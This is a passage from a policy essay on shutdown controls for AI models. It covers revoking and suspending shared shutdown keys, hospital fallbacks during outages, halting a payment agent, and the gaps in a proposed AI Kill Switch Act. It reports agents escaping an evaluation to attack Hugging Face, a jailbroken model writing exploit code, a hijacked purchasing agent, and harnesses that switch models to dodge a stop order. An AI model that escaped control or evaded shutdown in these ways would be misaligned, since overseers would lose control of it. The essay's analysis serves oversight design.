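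Any three of the new numbers still give 42. But if the suspended holder combines its old 117 with the new 51 and 66, the result is 37, which is the wrong key. The remaining holders must also destroy their old numbers, because 117 would still work with any two of those. If someone may already have collected three old numbers, the holders need a new key, and the servers have to reject the old one.

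DigiNotar's experience also shows the danger of cancelling only what is known to be bad. The company cancelled the false certificates it had found, but the others kept working until 1 September, when a change to the service that tells browsers whether a certificate is valid effectively cancelled them. Servers that obey shutdown orders should similarly accept only keys on a list of valid ones, rather than every key that nobody has cancelled.

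Cancelling a key works only on machines that check whether it has been cancelled. Hoogstraaten and colleagues note that old software such as Internet Explorer 6 did not query the revocation service. In a data centre, a forgotten server might still accept a cancelled key. After each revocation, technicians should send every server a harmless test order signed with the cancelled key and confirm that the server rejects it.

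### The investigation and the hearing

Investigators need to find out who used the key, whether they had a good reason, and whether anyone has also gained control of other holders. This may take a long time. When Fox-IT investigated DigiNotar, it made about 400 disk copies from 265 systems, and its final report came nearly a year after the investigation began. But the Dutch state published an interim report within a week. A panel could use interim findings like these to decide whether to continue a suspension, and reconsider if the full investigation changed them.

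The law on suspending bank officers helps show how long a holder can fairly wait for a hearing. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted the president of a bank in Kanawha, Iowa, for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. The law entitled him to a hearing within 30 days of requesting one, and a decision within 60 days of the hearing.

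The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld this procedure in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The original law let the agency suspend an indicted officer without any hearing. Congress added one in 1978, after a lower court objected to the law.

In *Mallen* the Court drew on the balancing test of *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about ending disability benefits before a hearing. The test weighs the harm to the person, the risk of a mistake and the extent to which extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest. The government's interest in *Mallen* was to protect depositors and public confidence in banks. A mistake was unlikely because a grand jury independent of the FDIC had already found probable cause to believe that the officer had committed a crime. The suspension added little harm because the indictment had already damaged his reputation.

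The same test would allow the review body to suspend a shutdown holder before a hearing, since an abuser could do serious damage in the meantime. But it wouldn't justify making the holder wait 90 days for that hearing. If only an alarm has flagged the holder, nobody independent has examined the evidence, and most holders flagged this way may be honest. The suspension could also be the first thing to damage the holder's reputation. The first hearing should therefore take place within days, and until then only those who need to know should be told about the suspension.

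A long wait can also make a hearing pointless. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a state suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after finding drugs in one of his horses. The Court ruled against the procedure because he was likely to serve the whole penalty before the state had to prove its case. Likewise, if someone framed an honest holder to keep it from acting on a particular night, a hearing three months later would come too late.

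In *Gilbert v. Homar* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a state to suspend a tenured public employee without pay before giving him notice or a hearing. The Court had already ruled that public employees who can be dismissed only for cause must get at least a limited hearing before dismissal. Similarly, it should be possible to suspend an institution's access to a shutdown key before a hearing, but not to revoke it until after one. These cases concern jobs, and an institution might have no comparable constitutional right. A law could still require a hearing, because hearing the institution's side makes a mistake less likely.

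### Reinstatement or revocation

A holder that the panel clears should get its place back with a new key. If some doubt remains, the panel could reinstate it under closer monitoring for a fixed period. The Energy Department similarly requires workers who return after treatment for drug or alcohol problems to take unannounced drug tests for three years.

Revocation should require evidence of abuse or of a lasting failure to do the job. The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5210.42* (2015) sets a lower standard for the military's nuclear personnel, who must leave the programme if the official who certifies them loses confidence in their reliability. That may be acceptable for soldiers whom the military can reassign, but for shutdown access it would let one official remove any holder without proving anything. Another part of the manual is more useful because it lets officials consider whether an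 accusation was unsubstantiated or a person promptly corrected a falsehood.

Browser makers also count honest reporting in a company's favour. Mozilla contrasts DigiNotar with Comodo, another certificate authority, which had detected, contained and immediately reported false certificates earlier that year. Mozilla worked with Comodo to block those certificates. It removed DigiNotar completely because the company had hidden its breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. If every lost key led to revocation, holders would have good reason to hide the loss, as DigiNotar hid its breach.

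Google removed another authority, Entrust, much more slowly. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Google announced the decision in June, but Chrome would block only certificates issued after 11 November, so earlier ones would work until they expired. Businesses could also override the block on their own networks. According to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*, Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had "no security implications". Even if he was right, a holder's record of failures can justify replacing it before it causes a disaster.

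Revocation should be faster when the danger is greater. A key that an attacker controls has to stop working within minutes, but a holder that keeps missing drills could keep its key for several months while a successor trains.

Sudden revocation can do a lot of harm if nobody has prepared a replacement. *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (DutchNews, 2011) reports that the hack nearly took most of the Dutch government's websites offline. *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) explains that Microsoft delayed blocking DigiNotar's certificates in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request, so that officials could replace them. The delay kept services running, but Dutch users had to wait longer for protection.

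Mozilla had also exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's own experts believed they were safe. The government withdrew that assurance after an audit, and Mozilla ended the exemption. The institution that asks for an exemption should not be the only one vouching that the exemption is safe.

### False accusations

An attacker who can't steal three keys might try to get honest holders suspended instead. If the review body suspended two of the five without replacing them, and three still had to agree, the chance of failing to stop the system would rise to 27%. Suspending a third holder would make a stop impossible, so a few convincing accusations might be enough to keep a dangerous system running.

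The best protection is to limit the effect an accusation can have. The list of stand-ins keeps the number of holders at five. The duty officer could be allowed to suspend only one holder, and the panel would have to approve any further suspension. The review body could also require more than one source. The Energy Department's rules require two officials to agree before someone is tested for drugs or alcohol because of suspicious behaviour. A tip can justify such a test if the source is credible and the information is independently corroborated.

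This protection is weaker if a thief signs the order with an honest holder's key, because the logs will correctly show that key. The duty officer would be right to suspend the key, even though its owner had done nothing wrong. The panel should therefore consider separately whether the key is safe and whether the holder is trustworthy. It could then give an innocent holder a new key without waiting for investigators to catch the thief.

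Limiting the duty officer to one suspension also means that, if three holders are conspiring, they still have enough signatures to stop the model while the panel is meeting. No rule can make it easy to remove several conspirators at once without also making it easy to remove several honest holders.

### Who removes the remover?

The review body could also become corrupt. It might suspend holders who resisted a political order, or fill the list of stand-ins with allies. A second body could supervise it, but that body would need a supervisor too, and so on.

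The chain of overseers can end if the institutions check each other in a circle. The review body could remove holders but not stop the model. The holders could stop the model but not choose their replacements, and any two of them could ask a court to examine the review body. The court could dismiss the review body's officials but would have no shutdown access. Anyone who wanted complete control would have to capture several institutions. The limits on suspension would also slow a corrupt duty officer, who could suspend only one holder, for three days, before needing the panel's agreement.

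This works only if the institutions are really independent. A government that appoints the reviewers, the judges and three of the five holders could control the whole process. Secret cooperation between institutions would have the same effect and might not show up in the logs or signatures.

No single body holds the power of removal on the web, because each browser maker decides for its own users. A reader commenting below Mozilla's announcement still objected that Mozilla was acting as "Judge, Jury and Executioner", and suggested that another competent authority take temporary control of DigiNotar's role. Mozilla's Daniel Veditz replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place on the list and that users who disagreed could choose another browser. He also said that a new manager couldn't recall the false certificates already in use.

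His last point is weaker for a shutdown key, because servers can reject everything signed with the old key. This makes temporary control by a stand-in more practical here than it was for DigiNotar. His point about choice also applies less well here, since a hospital that disagreed with a review body could hardly choose another.

The developer, the cloud company and the hospital could each keep their own list of valid keys, as browser makers do, so that none of them could remove a key holder everywhere alone. But their lists might differ. According to DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, the last acceptable issue dates for Entrust certificates were 11 November for Chrome, 15 November for Apple and 30 November for Mozilla. Differing lists could be dangerous in an emergency if the cloud company accepted a shutdown order that the developer rejected. For the hospital's model, a single list that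 needs several signatures to change is probably safer.

### A government that ignores revocation

Suppose one of the five holders is a government agency, and the panel revokes its access for trying to cut off a newspaper. The technical measures can still work if the government rejects the decision, because the developer's servers would ignore the agency's key and its signature would no longer count towards the required three. Holders in other countries could also refuse to help the agency.

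But a government may not need a key, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. It could order the developer to put the agency's key back on the list, or to shut down the model without any of the key holders' signatures. A court could declare such an order unlawful, but that would help only if the government obeyed the court.

Revoking the agency's key would still make abuse harder to hide, because the government would then need people at the company to carry out its order, and they could refuse. Putting some servers and key holders abroad would make it easier to refuse, but would give foreign governments more power over the hospital's model.

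An international body might have more standing than a private panel to revoke a government's access. Barnett and Scher list international legitimacy as one advantage of their proposed Off Switch and the difficulty of implementing it as one drawback. A body that could force a powerful state to comply would also raise the same problem of who could remove it. A hospital therefore can't rely on revocation to protect it from its own government, and has to be able to treat patients without the model.

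## How can essential services continue through a shutdown?

A hospital that can treat patients without its AI model has less to fear from anyone who threatens to turn the model off. In the earlier blackmail example, paying $1 million looked sensible because refusing meant an expected loss of $2 million. A fallback that cut the cost of a shutdown by four-fifths would reduce that loss to $400,000, so paying would no longer make sense. Fallbacks also make a justified shutdown easier, because a developer has less reason to hesitate if its customers can carry on.

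The kind of fallback a hospital needs depends on how long the shutdown lasts and how many other organisations lose service at the same time.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. Technicians couldn't repair them over the internet and had to go to each machine.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on US hospitals. They were already scanning hospitals' internet-facing systems to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage with the two weeks before it. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Among the disruptions they detected by scanning internet addresses, 58.1% ended within six hours, but 7.8% lasted more than 48 hours. The 1,098 services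 that failed included 239 directly related to patient care, such as fetal monitoring and access to scans.

These figures come from outside the hospitals, so they don't show whether staff worked around the failures or whether any patient was harmed. The study also covered only hospitals that use Epic's records software.

*Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, cites an average of more than 24 days on emergency procedures for hospitals that have to use them after a successful cyberattack. Engineers could probably restart a hosted AI model faster than that after an accident, but a hostile shutdown may continue until somebody removes the person behind it. Losing one AI model should be less disruptive than a cyberattack, which can disable much of a hospital's own network. Still, Claude Fable 5 was off for 19 days in June 2026, and a fallback that gets a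 hospital through one night may not last that long.

### Another model or provider

The cheapest fallback is usually an earlier model from the same developer. The hospital's staff know it and the hospital's contract may already cover it, but it doesn't help if the developer's whole service stops or the developer closes the hospital's account.

A second developer's model would help in those cases, but it costs more. The hospital has to connect the model to its records and rosters, test it, and test it again whenever either model changes. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same few models. He recommends that organisations first list the important processes that use AI, the providers they rely on and the systems connected to them. The hospital might discover from this list that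 two of its software vendors use the same model.

Two developers may also rent machines from the same cloud company. Suppose each developer's service is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both services are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. But if outages at a shared cloud company cause half of each service's downtime, both are down at the same time for about 44 hours a year, 50 times as long.

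The table compares five fallbacks for the hospital. It assumes that each one is ready to use before the shutdown.

| Fallback | The developer's whole service stops | A shared cloud company fails | One government stops all its country's developers | The hospital's own computers fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model, same developer | No | No | No | No |
| Second developer, same country and cloud company | Yes | No | No | No |
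| Second developer, different country and cloud company | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Published model on the hospital's own servers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trained staff with paper forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Running a published model on its own servers gives the hospital the most independence of the four AI options. The hospital would have to buy and maintain the hardware, though, and might get a weaker model. It would also be responsible for finding and fixing the model's flaws.

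### Working without AI

Perez argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a legal duty to keep essential services going without AI. No current law he examined requires this. These institutions would have to provide only a minimum set by rules for each sector, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. He also proposes that they keep offline copies of essential records and practise restoring them. The authority that supervises AI would need its own plan for continuing to work after stopping a system it used.

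Paper and trained staff are the only fallback in the table that works in every case, which is a good argument for Perez's proposal. A minimum service also costs less than a complete duplicate, but it has limited capacity. If 15 patients arrive each hour and nurses can triage only 12 without the model's draft notes, 18 people will be waiting after six hours. The plan therefore has to specify who is seen first and when to send ambulances elsewhere.

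Staff also need to practice manual procedures. Tully and colleagues note that hospitals are often poorly prepared for these procedures and that medical errors become more likely when staff use them. A nurse who joined after the hospital adopted the model may never have written a full set of triage notes without it.

The hospital may have no adequate manual substitute for the model that reads its security alerts, because a person can't read them as fast. The staff could instead disconnect the most sensitive systems from the internet until the model is running again. That would give an intruder fewer ways in, but doctors might lose access to test results from outside laboratories.

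### Notice and priority

A developer could withdraw a model in stages by refusing new tasks, letting current ones finish, and then closing the service. Advance notice gives customers time to start a fallback. China already requires providers of human-like AI services to notify users before a service ends, according to Perez, though those rules were not written for hospitals.

If a provider gives notice before a shutdown, a dangerous model keeps running in the meantime, and an attacker who knows that access will soon end has a reason to hurry. Notice therefore suits retirements, contract disputes and faults that do harm slowly. In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to take Fable down. Even if it had warned its customers immediately, a hospital could have called in a few extra nurses but probably could not have tested another model.

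A malicious holder won't give notice voluntarily, but the developer could program its servers to require it. For example, an order to close a hospital's account could take effect only after 24 hours, unless several holders had signed it as an emergency. The delay would give the hospital a day to contest the order or prepare.

Critical users could also keep their service while others lose it, or get it back first. In June, officials restored Claude Mythos 5 to a list of American organisations before anyone else. But whoever draws up such a list can reward allies and leave out critics. The developer may not know who belongs on it, just as Viasat didn't know that a large wind farm relied on its satellites. Thieves would also have more reason to steal a hospital's account if it stayed open during a shutdown. And keeping it open would be a mistake if the model were corrupting triage notes.

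If thousands of customers switch to the same fallback provider on the same evening, it may not have enough computing power for all of them. The hospital could pay to reserve capacity in advance.

### Stopping an agent during payments

Imagine a payment service whose AI agent checks suppliers' invoices and pays them. Someone stops the agent at two in the afternoon, when hundreds of payments are at different stages. Some instructions will already have reached the bank, a problem that Gulf News illustrates with a similar example. A sensible order of work would be:

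1. **Prevent new payments.** Staff revoke the agent's permission to pay and cancel its scheduled jobs and automatic retries. They save the logs somewhere the agent can't change them.
2. **Ask the bank for the status of every payment.** If the agent sent an instruction but received no reply, staff must not send it again until they know whether the first one went through, or they might pay twice.
3. **Check the suppliers' bank details against an offline copy.** If the agent changed an account number, a payment made by hand would go to the wrong place too.
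4. **Review payments that the bank is still holding, starting with those about to settle.** Staff release the ones that match a genuine invoice and the offline details, and cancel or extend the hold on the rest.
5. **Finish or reverse incomplete transfers.** If money has left the customer's account but hasn't reached the supplier, staff must either complete the payment or return the money.
6. **Trace completed payments that look wrong.** It's too late to cancel these, so staff have to ask the receiving banks to return the money, beginning with the largest sums.
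7. **Pay urgent bills by hand.** A second employee checks each one.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with security agencies from four other countries, includes a scenario that shows why the bank's records matter in the second step. An attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker took every action under the trusted agent's identity.

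A delay before settlement, which Perez recommends for some transfers, would give staff more time. Suppose the agent makes 200 payments an hour and goes wrong half an hour before it is stopped, so 100 payments are suspect. If the bank holds each payment for an hour, all 100 are recoverable when the agent is stopped, and staff have half an hour before the first one settles. If it holds them for ten minutes, only about 33 are recoverable, and the first of those settles immediately.

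If a malicious holder stops an agent that was working properly, nearly all pending payments will be genuine, and delaying them will mostly hurt suppliers. Staff may not know this at first, so they should still follow the same steps. They can release payments faster once the bank's records and the supplier details match.

Gulf News recommends deciding before an incident who may approve a restart. That person should wait until staff have dealt with unfinished payments and scheduled work, because a restarted agent could repeat payments someone has already made by hand.

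### How prepared are organisations?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, quotes its advice that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug". Doing so may require cutting an agent's network access and its connection to the model, as well as stopping the agent's own program. The NCSC also suggests that organisations may want to run agents during office hours first, and at night only once the controls have proved effective. More staff would then also be around to take over the work if an agent stopped during this first stage.

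In May, the five countries' agencies gave stricter advice, to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If every organisation did so, losing an agent would rarely interrupt an essential service. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure, so many organisations will need a fallback anyway.

A poll by ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, suggests that few organisations have practised stopping an AI system (*AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 2026). Of more than 3,400 people polled in such jobs, 56% didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 32% believed they could do it within an hour. Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and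 tested it regularly. Some respondents may not know about their colleagues' plans, so the poll doesn't show that 56% of organisations would be slow.

ITPro also cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, 79% of whom lacked a tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells data-security software and may benefit from such a finding, but the result is broadly consistent with ISACA's. These figures all concern the ability to stop an AI system, not how many hospitals or banks could keep working afterwards.

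### Shutdown drills

ControlAI proposes a full shutdown of all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that don't comply. It compares these drills to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which operators test every hour.

This kind of drill would show whether each developer could stop its service on command. It might also reveal dependencies that nobody had listed, and losing ten minutes of service a year seems minor by comparison. But unlike a hotline test, which interrupts nobody, the drill would stop every hospital's model at once. Restarting is also risky. If each of ten developers had a 1% chance of failing to restart properly after a drill, at least one would have trouble in about 18% of years.

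A five-minute drill is also too short to test most fallbacks. Nurses could wait for the triage model to come back and never use the paper forms. Shutting down all providers at once wouldn't test switching between them, because none would be available. An attacker who knew the date could break into a network while the models that protect it were off, or pass off a real attack as part of the drill.

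A hospital would learn more from smaller, longer drills. It could run one ward without AI for a four-hour shift, with extra nurses present, and switch its alert sorting to the second provider on another day. Developers could test their full-shutdown procedures on a copy of the service that has no customers. A brief national drill might still be worthwhile once the smaller drills had gone well, because only a wider test would show whether too many organisations were relying on the same fallback.

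### When a fallback keeps a dangerous agent running

Easy switching between models can also defeat a justified shutdown. Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that an agent's harness, the software that runs it, can change models. If a developer cut off a payment agent's access to a model because the agent was sending money to a fraudster, an automatic fallback to another model could resume the payments within seconds.

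A stop order should specify whether it covers the model or the agent that uses it. If someone maliciously withdraws a sound model, the agent should be able to switch to another, but switching won't make an agent safe if it has harmful instructions or a compromised tool. To stop the payment agent, the bank would revoke the agent's credentials, so it couldn't pay anyone whatever model it used. To stop only the model, the developer would cut off access to it, and an employee would decide whether the agent could continue with an approved substitute.

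An agent that can move money or alter patient records should wait for an employee's approval before switching to a backup. Waiting could be dangerous for the hospital's security alerts overnight, so the hospital could let a tool that only sorts alerts switch automatically, as long as it can't delete them or change other systems.

These rules won't restrain someone who controls a dangerous agent's harness and wants the agent to keep running. Axios reports that companies are experimenting with ways to shut down the resources such agents need. Developers and cloud companies could also share a list of stopped agents and refuse to serve them. But if a malicious holder added the hospital's agent to that list, the hospital would lose its main provider and its fallback at once. Adding an agent should require several signatures, and each entry should expire unless the signatories renew it. The list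 should also name individual agents rather than customers, so the hospital could start a different agent.

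## How do proposed laws guard against misuse of a shutdown power?

A fallback can get a hospital through a wrongful shutdown, but preventing one depends partly on the law that creates the shutdown power. The most detailed American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and would let the secretary of homeland security order them to do so. Its safeguards mostly protect the company that receives an order rather than the people who depend on the system.

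### Which companies and systems the bill covers

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others through a hosted or similar service. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

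The developer of the hospital network's model would probably qualify, and a large cloud company that resells access to it might too. The hospital network wouldn't, because it uses the model but doesn't sell it. A developer that only publishes its models' weights would probably also be exempt.

The revenue test could exempt new models. The bill refers only to revenue from "such technology", which could mean each model separately or all of a company's large models together. If the test applies to each model separately, Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025, would have been exempt until 2027 at the earliest. If it applies to all of them together, an established developer's new model would be covered from its first day.

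The secretary could settle the question, because the bill requires the secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. These updates would help keep the law current as the technology changes, but they also give the official who can order shutdowns a large say in which companies have to obey.

### What triggers an order

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

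- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend

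Only the second kind requires any harm. The fourth is so broad that it could include ordinary faults, which might make it easy for an official to find a pretext for a shutdown. If the hospital asked its model to share night shifts fairly and it minimised overtime instead, the model would arguably be pursuing an unintended goal.

The trigger is also narrower than some supporters suggest, because the emergency clause applies only after a covered incident. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the bill for empowering the government to act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". But if researchers found that anyone could use the hospital's model to break into other hospitals, the secretary couldn't order a shutdown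 until a covered incident had occurred.

The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the homeland security department. The secretary would also have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, but neither could veto the order. The bill doesn't require the secretary to record their advice or tell Congress if either disagreed.

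### What the secretary could order

Covered companies would need to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut down the whole system. An emergency order could require any of these actions, but it would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A company could therefore object to a full shutdown if suspending one account would have been enough.

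However, this test compares the order with the incident and doesn't cover the harm the shutdown could cause. If the hospital's model had helped cause a serious accident at a chemical plant, a full shutdown might be proportionate to the accident but still endanger patients.

Under the bill, the secretary would write rules on what companies must be able to do. The secretary would have to consider requiring graduated measures, including slowing the system, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. The secretary would also have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

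A duty to consider requiring backups is weak, because the secretary could decide that they cost too much and leave them out. Even if the rules required developers to be able to switch the hospital to an earlier model, an emergency order wouldn't have to use that ability. It would be safer to forbid a full shutdown unless lesser measures would fail, and to require the secretary to state how essential services will continue.

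The power over individual accounts could be the easiest to abuse. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that they or the secretary identify as posing a risk of a covered incident or of a violation of the law or the company's terms of service. After a covered incident, the secretary could name a newspaper's account, claim that it was likely to break those terms and order the company to suspend it. A court might well find this disproportionate if the newspaper had nothing to do with the incident, but the newspaper would be without the service until the court ruled. Congress could drop the terms-of-service ground with little loss, since companies can already enforce their own terms.

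A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or similar means. Preserving the weights would make it possible to restore the model later. Notifying users is one of the bill's better protections against abuse, because it would make it harder for an official to cut someone off secretly.

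### Penalties

Violations could cost a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violated the emergency clause. At the maximum emergency rate, 25 days of fines would equal the annual revenue of a company that had only just met the revenue threshold. The department would have to give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing before fining it, but not before ordering the shutdown. Most companies would probably obey a doubtful order and challenge it afterwards.

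Another clause could protect a company that fails to stop a system. A violation caused by a "technical defect" doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. If a developer's shutdown mechanism broke during an emergency, the developer could argue that it had committed no violation as long as it repaired the mechanism in that time.

The bill contains no penalty for an official who misuses the power.

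### How a company could challenge an order

Suppose that at six on a Friday evening, the secretary orders the developer to stop the hospital's model. The developer has 48 hours, until six on Sunday, to petition the secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. If the developer files at the last minute, the secretary has until the following Friday evening to decide, so the model could be off for a week before the developer gets an answer. If the secretary doesn't reply by then, the petition fails automatically.

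The secretary who gave the order would also decide the petition. A petition might get an honest mistake corrected, for example if the secretary learns that the hospital had no working fallback. But a malicious secretary could wait five days without having to give reasons that a judge could examine.

The developer would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill doesn't require the developer to petition the secretary first, and it doesn't stop the court from suspending the order while it hears the case. But the bill sets no deadline for the court. The same court upheld the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic almost seven months after the Pentagon made it.

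Only the company that received the order could use either route. The hospital or the newspaper might try to sue under general administrative law, but the bill gives them no right to a quick answer. They would mostly have to rely on the developer, which might obey without challenging the order's legal basis, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

After each order, the secretary would have to send Congress a report that identifies the company, the actions ordered and the determination behind them. The bill sets no deadline for this report and doesn't require the secretary to publish it or describe the harm to users. Nonpublic information that companies submit would also be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets, but could also prevent people affected by a shutdown from seeing the evidence for it.

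### What the bill leaves out

The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine. An impostor could exploit this, because a company might comply without checking for fear of a fine of $20 million a day. CISA would have to publish shutdown standards within 180 days, and these could cover digital signatures and calls to confirm an order. But the standards would be voluntary and due 90 days later than the binding rules.

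The bill also sets no time limit on orders. An order would last until the secretary withdrew it or a court overturned it, much like the June letter's "until further notice". A company wouldn't know what it had to prove to turn its system back on, or who would judge the proof. Officials could use that uncertainty to demand commitments unrelated to the original incident.

There is no procedure for taking the power away from a secretary or CISA director suspected of abusing it. The president could dismiss either of them, but a president who wanted the shutdown wouldn't. Congress could impeach the secretary, but the hospital couldn't wait that long. A court could cancel the order, but the same official could then issue another, as the Interior Department did after Deepwater Horizon.

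The first three gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Congress could require each shutdown order to be signed, to list the conditions for restoring service, and to expire after three days unless a judge extends it. Removing an official is harder because Congress would have to decide who outside the president's control could suspend the official's power, and who would use it during the suspension.

### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

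On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days later. Their press release presents the bill as addressing the problems caused by that attack and by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But the text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. The attack therefore probably had little influence on the wording, though it gave the sponsors a vivid example and a reason to act quickly.

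That may be why the bill fits the attack so poorly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident has to occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its flaws. OpenAI said the breach happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to "pursue advanced exploitation".

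Without the exclusion, any failure in a test could lead to a government order, so companies would have a reason to test less. The department could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment". But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reply that its evaluation was still under way.

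OpenAI could also argue that the bill doesn't apply because it covers companies that offer their technology to others, and DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) identifies the model as a pre-release version of GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI sold other models, so this objection depends on the same unclear phrase as the revenue test. OpenAI could also deny that the agents pursued an unintended goal, since, as Thierer told Reason, they did what they were directed to do. They were instructed to find and exploit flaws, but OpenAI hadn't intended them to attack Hugging Face.

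The secretary could bring unreleased models under the law by updating the definitions, but could not change what counts as an incident in the same way. Congress could solve the problem by ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system affects anything outside the test.

Even then, an order would have come too late to stop this attack, which ended before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it.

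It might not have covered the June shutdown of Fable and Mythos either. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" to stop them. But Fable was following a user's request when it wrote the exploit code, and no published account mentions 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The government would have had to make the weak argument that the jailbreak amounted to a loss of control.

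The bill also leaves export law in place, so an official could avoid the new procedure by sending a letter like Howard Lutnick's. The official would then not have to report to Congress or reply to the company within five days. If Congress wants its safeguards to apply whenever the government stops a running model, it would also have to prevent officials from using export law to avoid them.

### Would the switch become a target?

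Critics argued in CyberScoop and the Washington Examiner that a compulsory switch would give attackers new opportunities. This objection is strongest if the government has its own remote connection to the models, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't require one. The company would build and operate the mechanism, and the secretary would order the company to use it. Someone who broke into the department's computers would still have to persuade the company's staff to act.

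The bill would still create some risks. A forged order would be more useful to an attacker if companies had to obey real ones. The department could also check compliance through telemetry, which is data a system sends about its own activity. If companies had to send this data continuously, an attacker could study it to learn when a system was most heavily used. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring orders to be authenticated and limiting the data that companies have to send.

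A more serious danger is that the official who lawfully holds the power will misuse it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* reports that the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. Thierer considers the power "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to solve an emergency. He offers no way to measure that likelihood, but the broad trigger and the lack of a time limit support his concern.

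Supporters make a stronger case for requiring a working shutdown switch than for letting the government order its use. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that companies able to monitor and stop their agents "will ship faster" and win customers that competitors can't. Companies would have that advantage even if the government never ordered a shutdown. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the question was about the capability, so the result doesn't show that voters want the homeland security secretary to control it.

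### Bills that leave the decision to companies

California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. It would also have required them to consider, as appropriate, the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

S.B. 1047 would have protected the hospital better than the federal bill on this point, because it would have required the developer to consider critical infrastructure when shutting a model down. The federal bill requires the secretary to consider it only when writing rules. But S.B. 1047 required the developer to consider infrastructure only "as appropriate," which left a lot of discretion, and the clause didn't require a backup or let the hospital object.

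Jackson (2025), in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*, reports that OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face publicly opposed S.B. 1047. Critics called its requirements "technically infeasible". For hosted models, this is a weak objection to the shutdown duty the bill would have imposed, because developers can already shut those models down.

US Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that the bill would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch. The company would decide when to use it.

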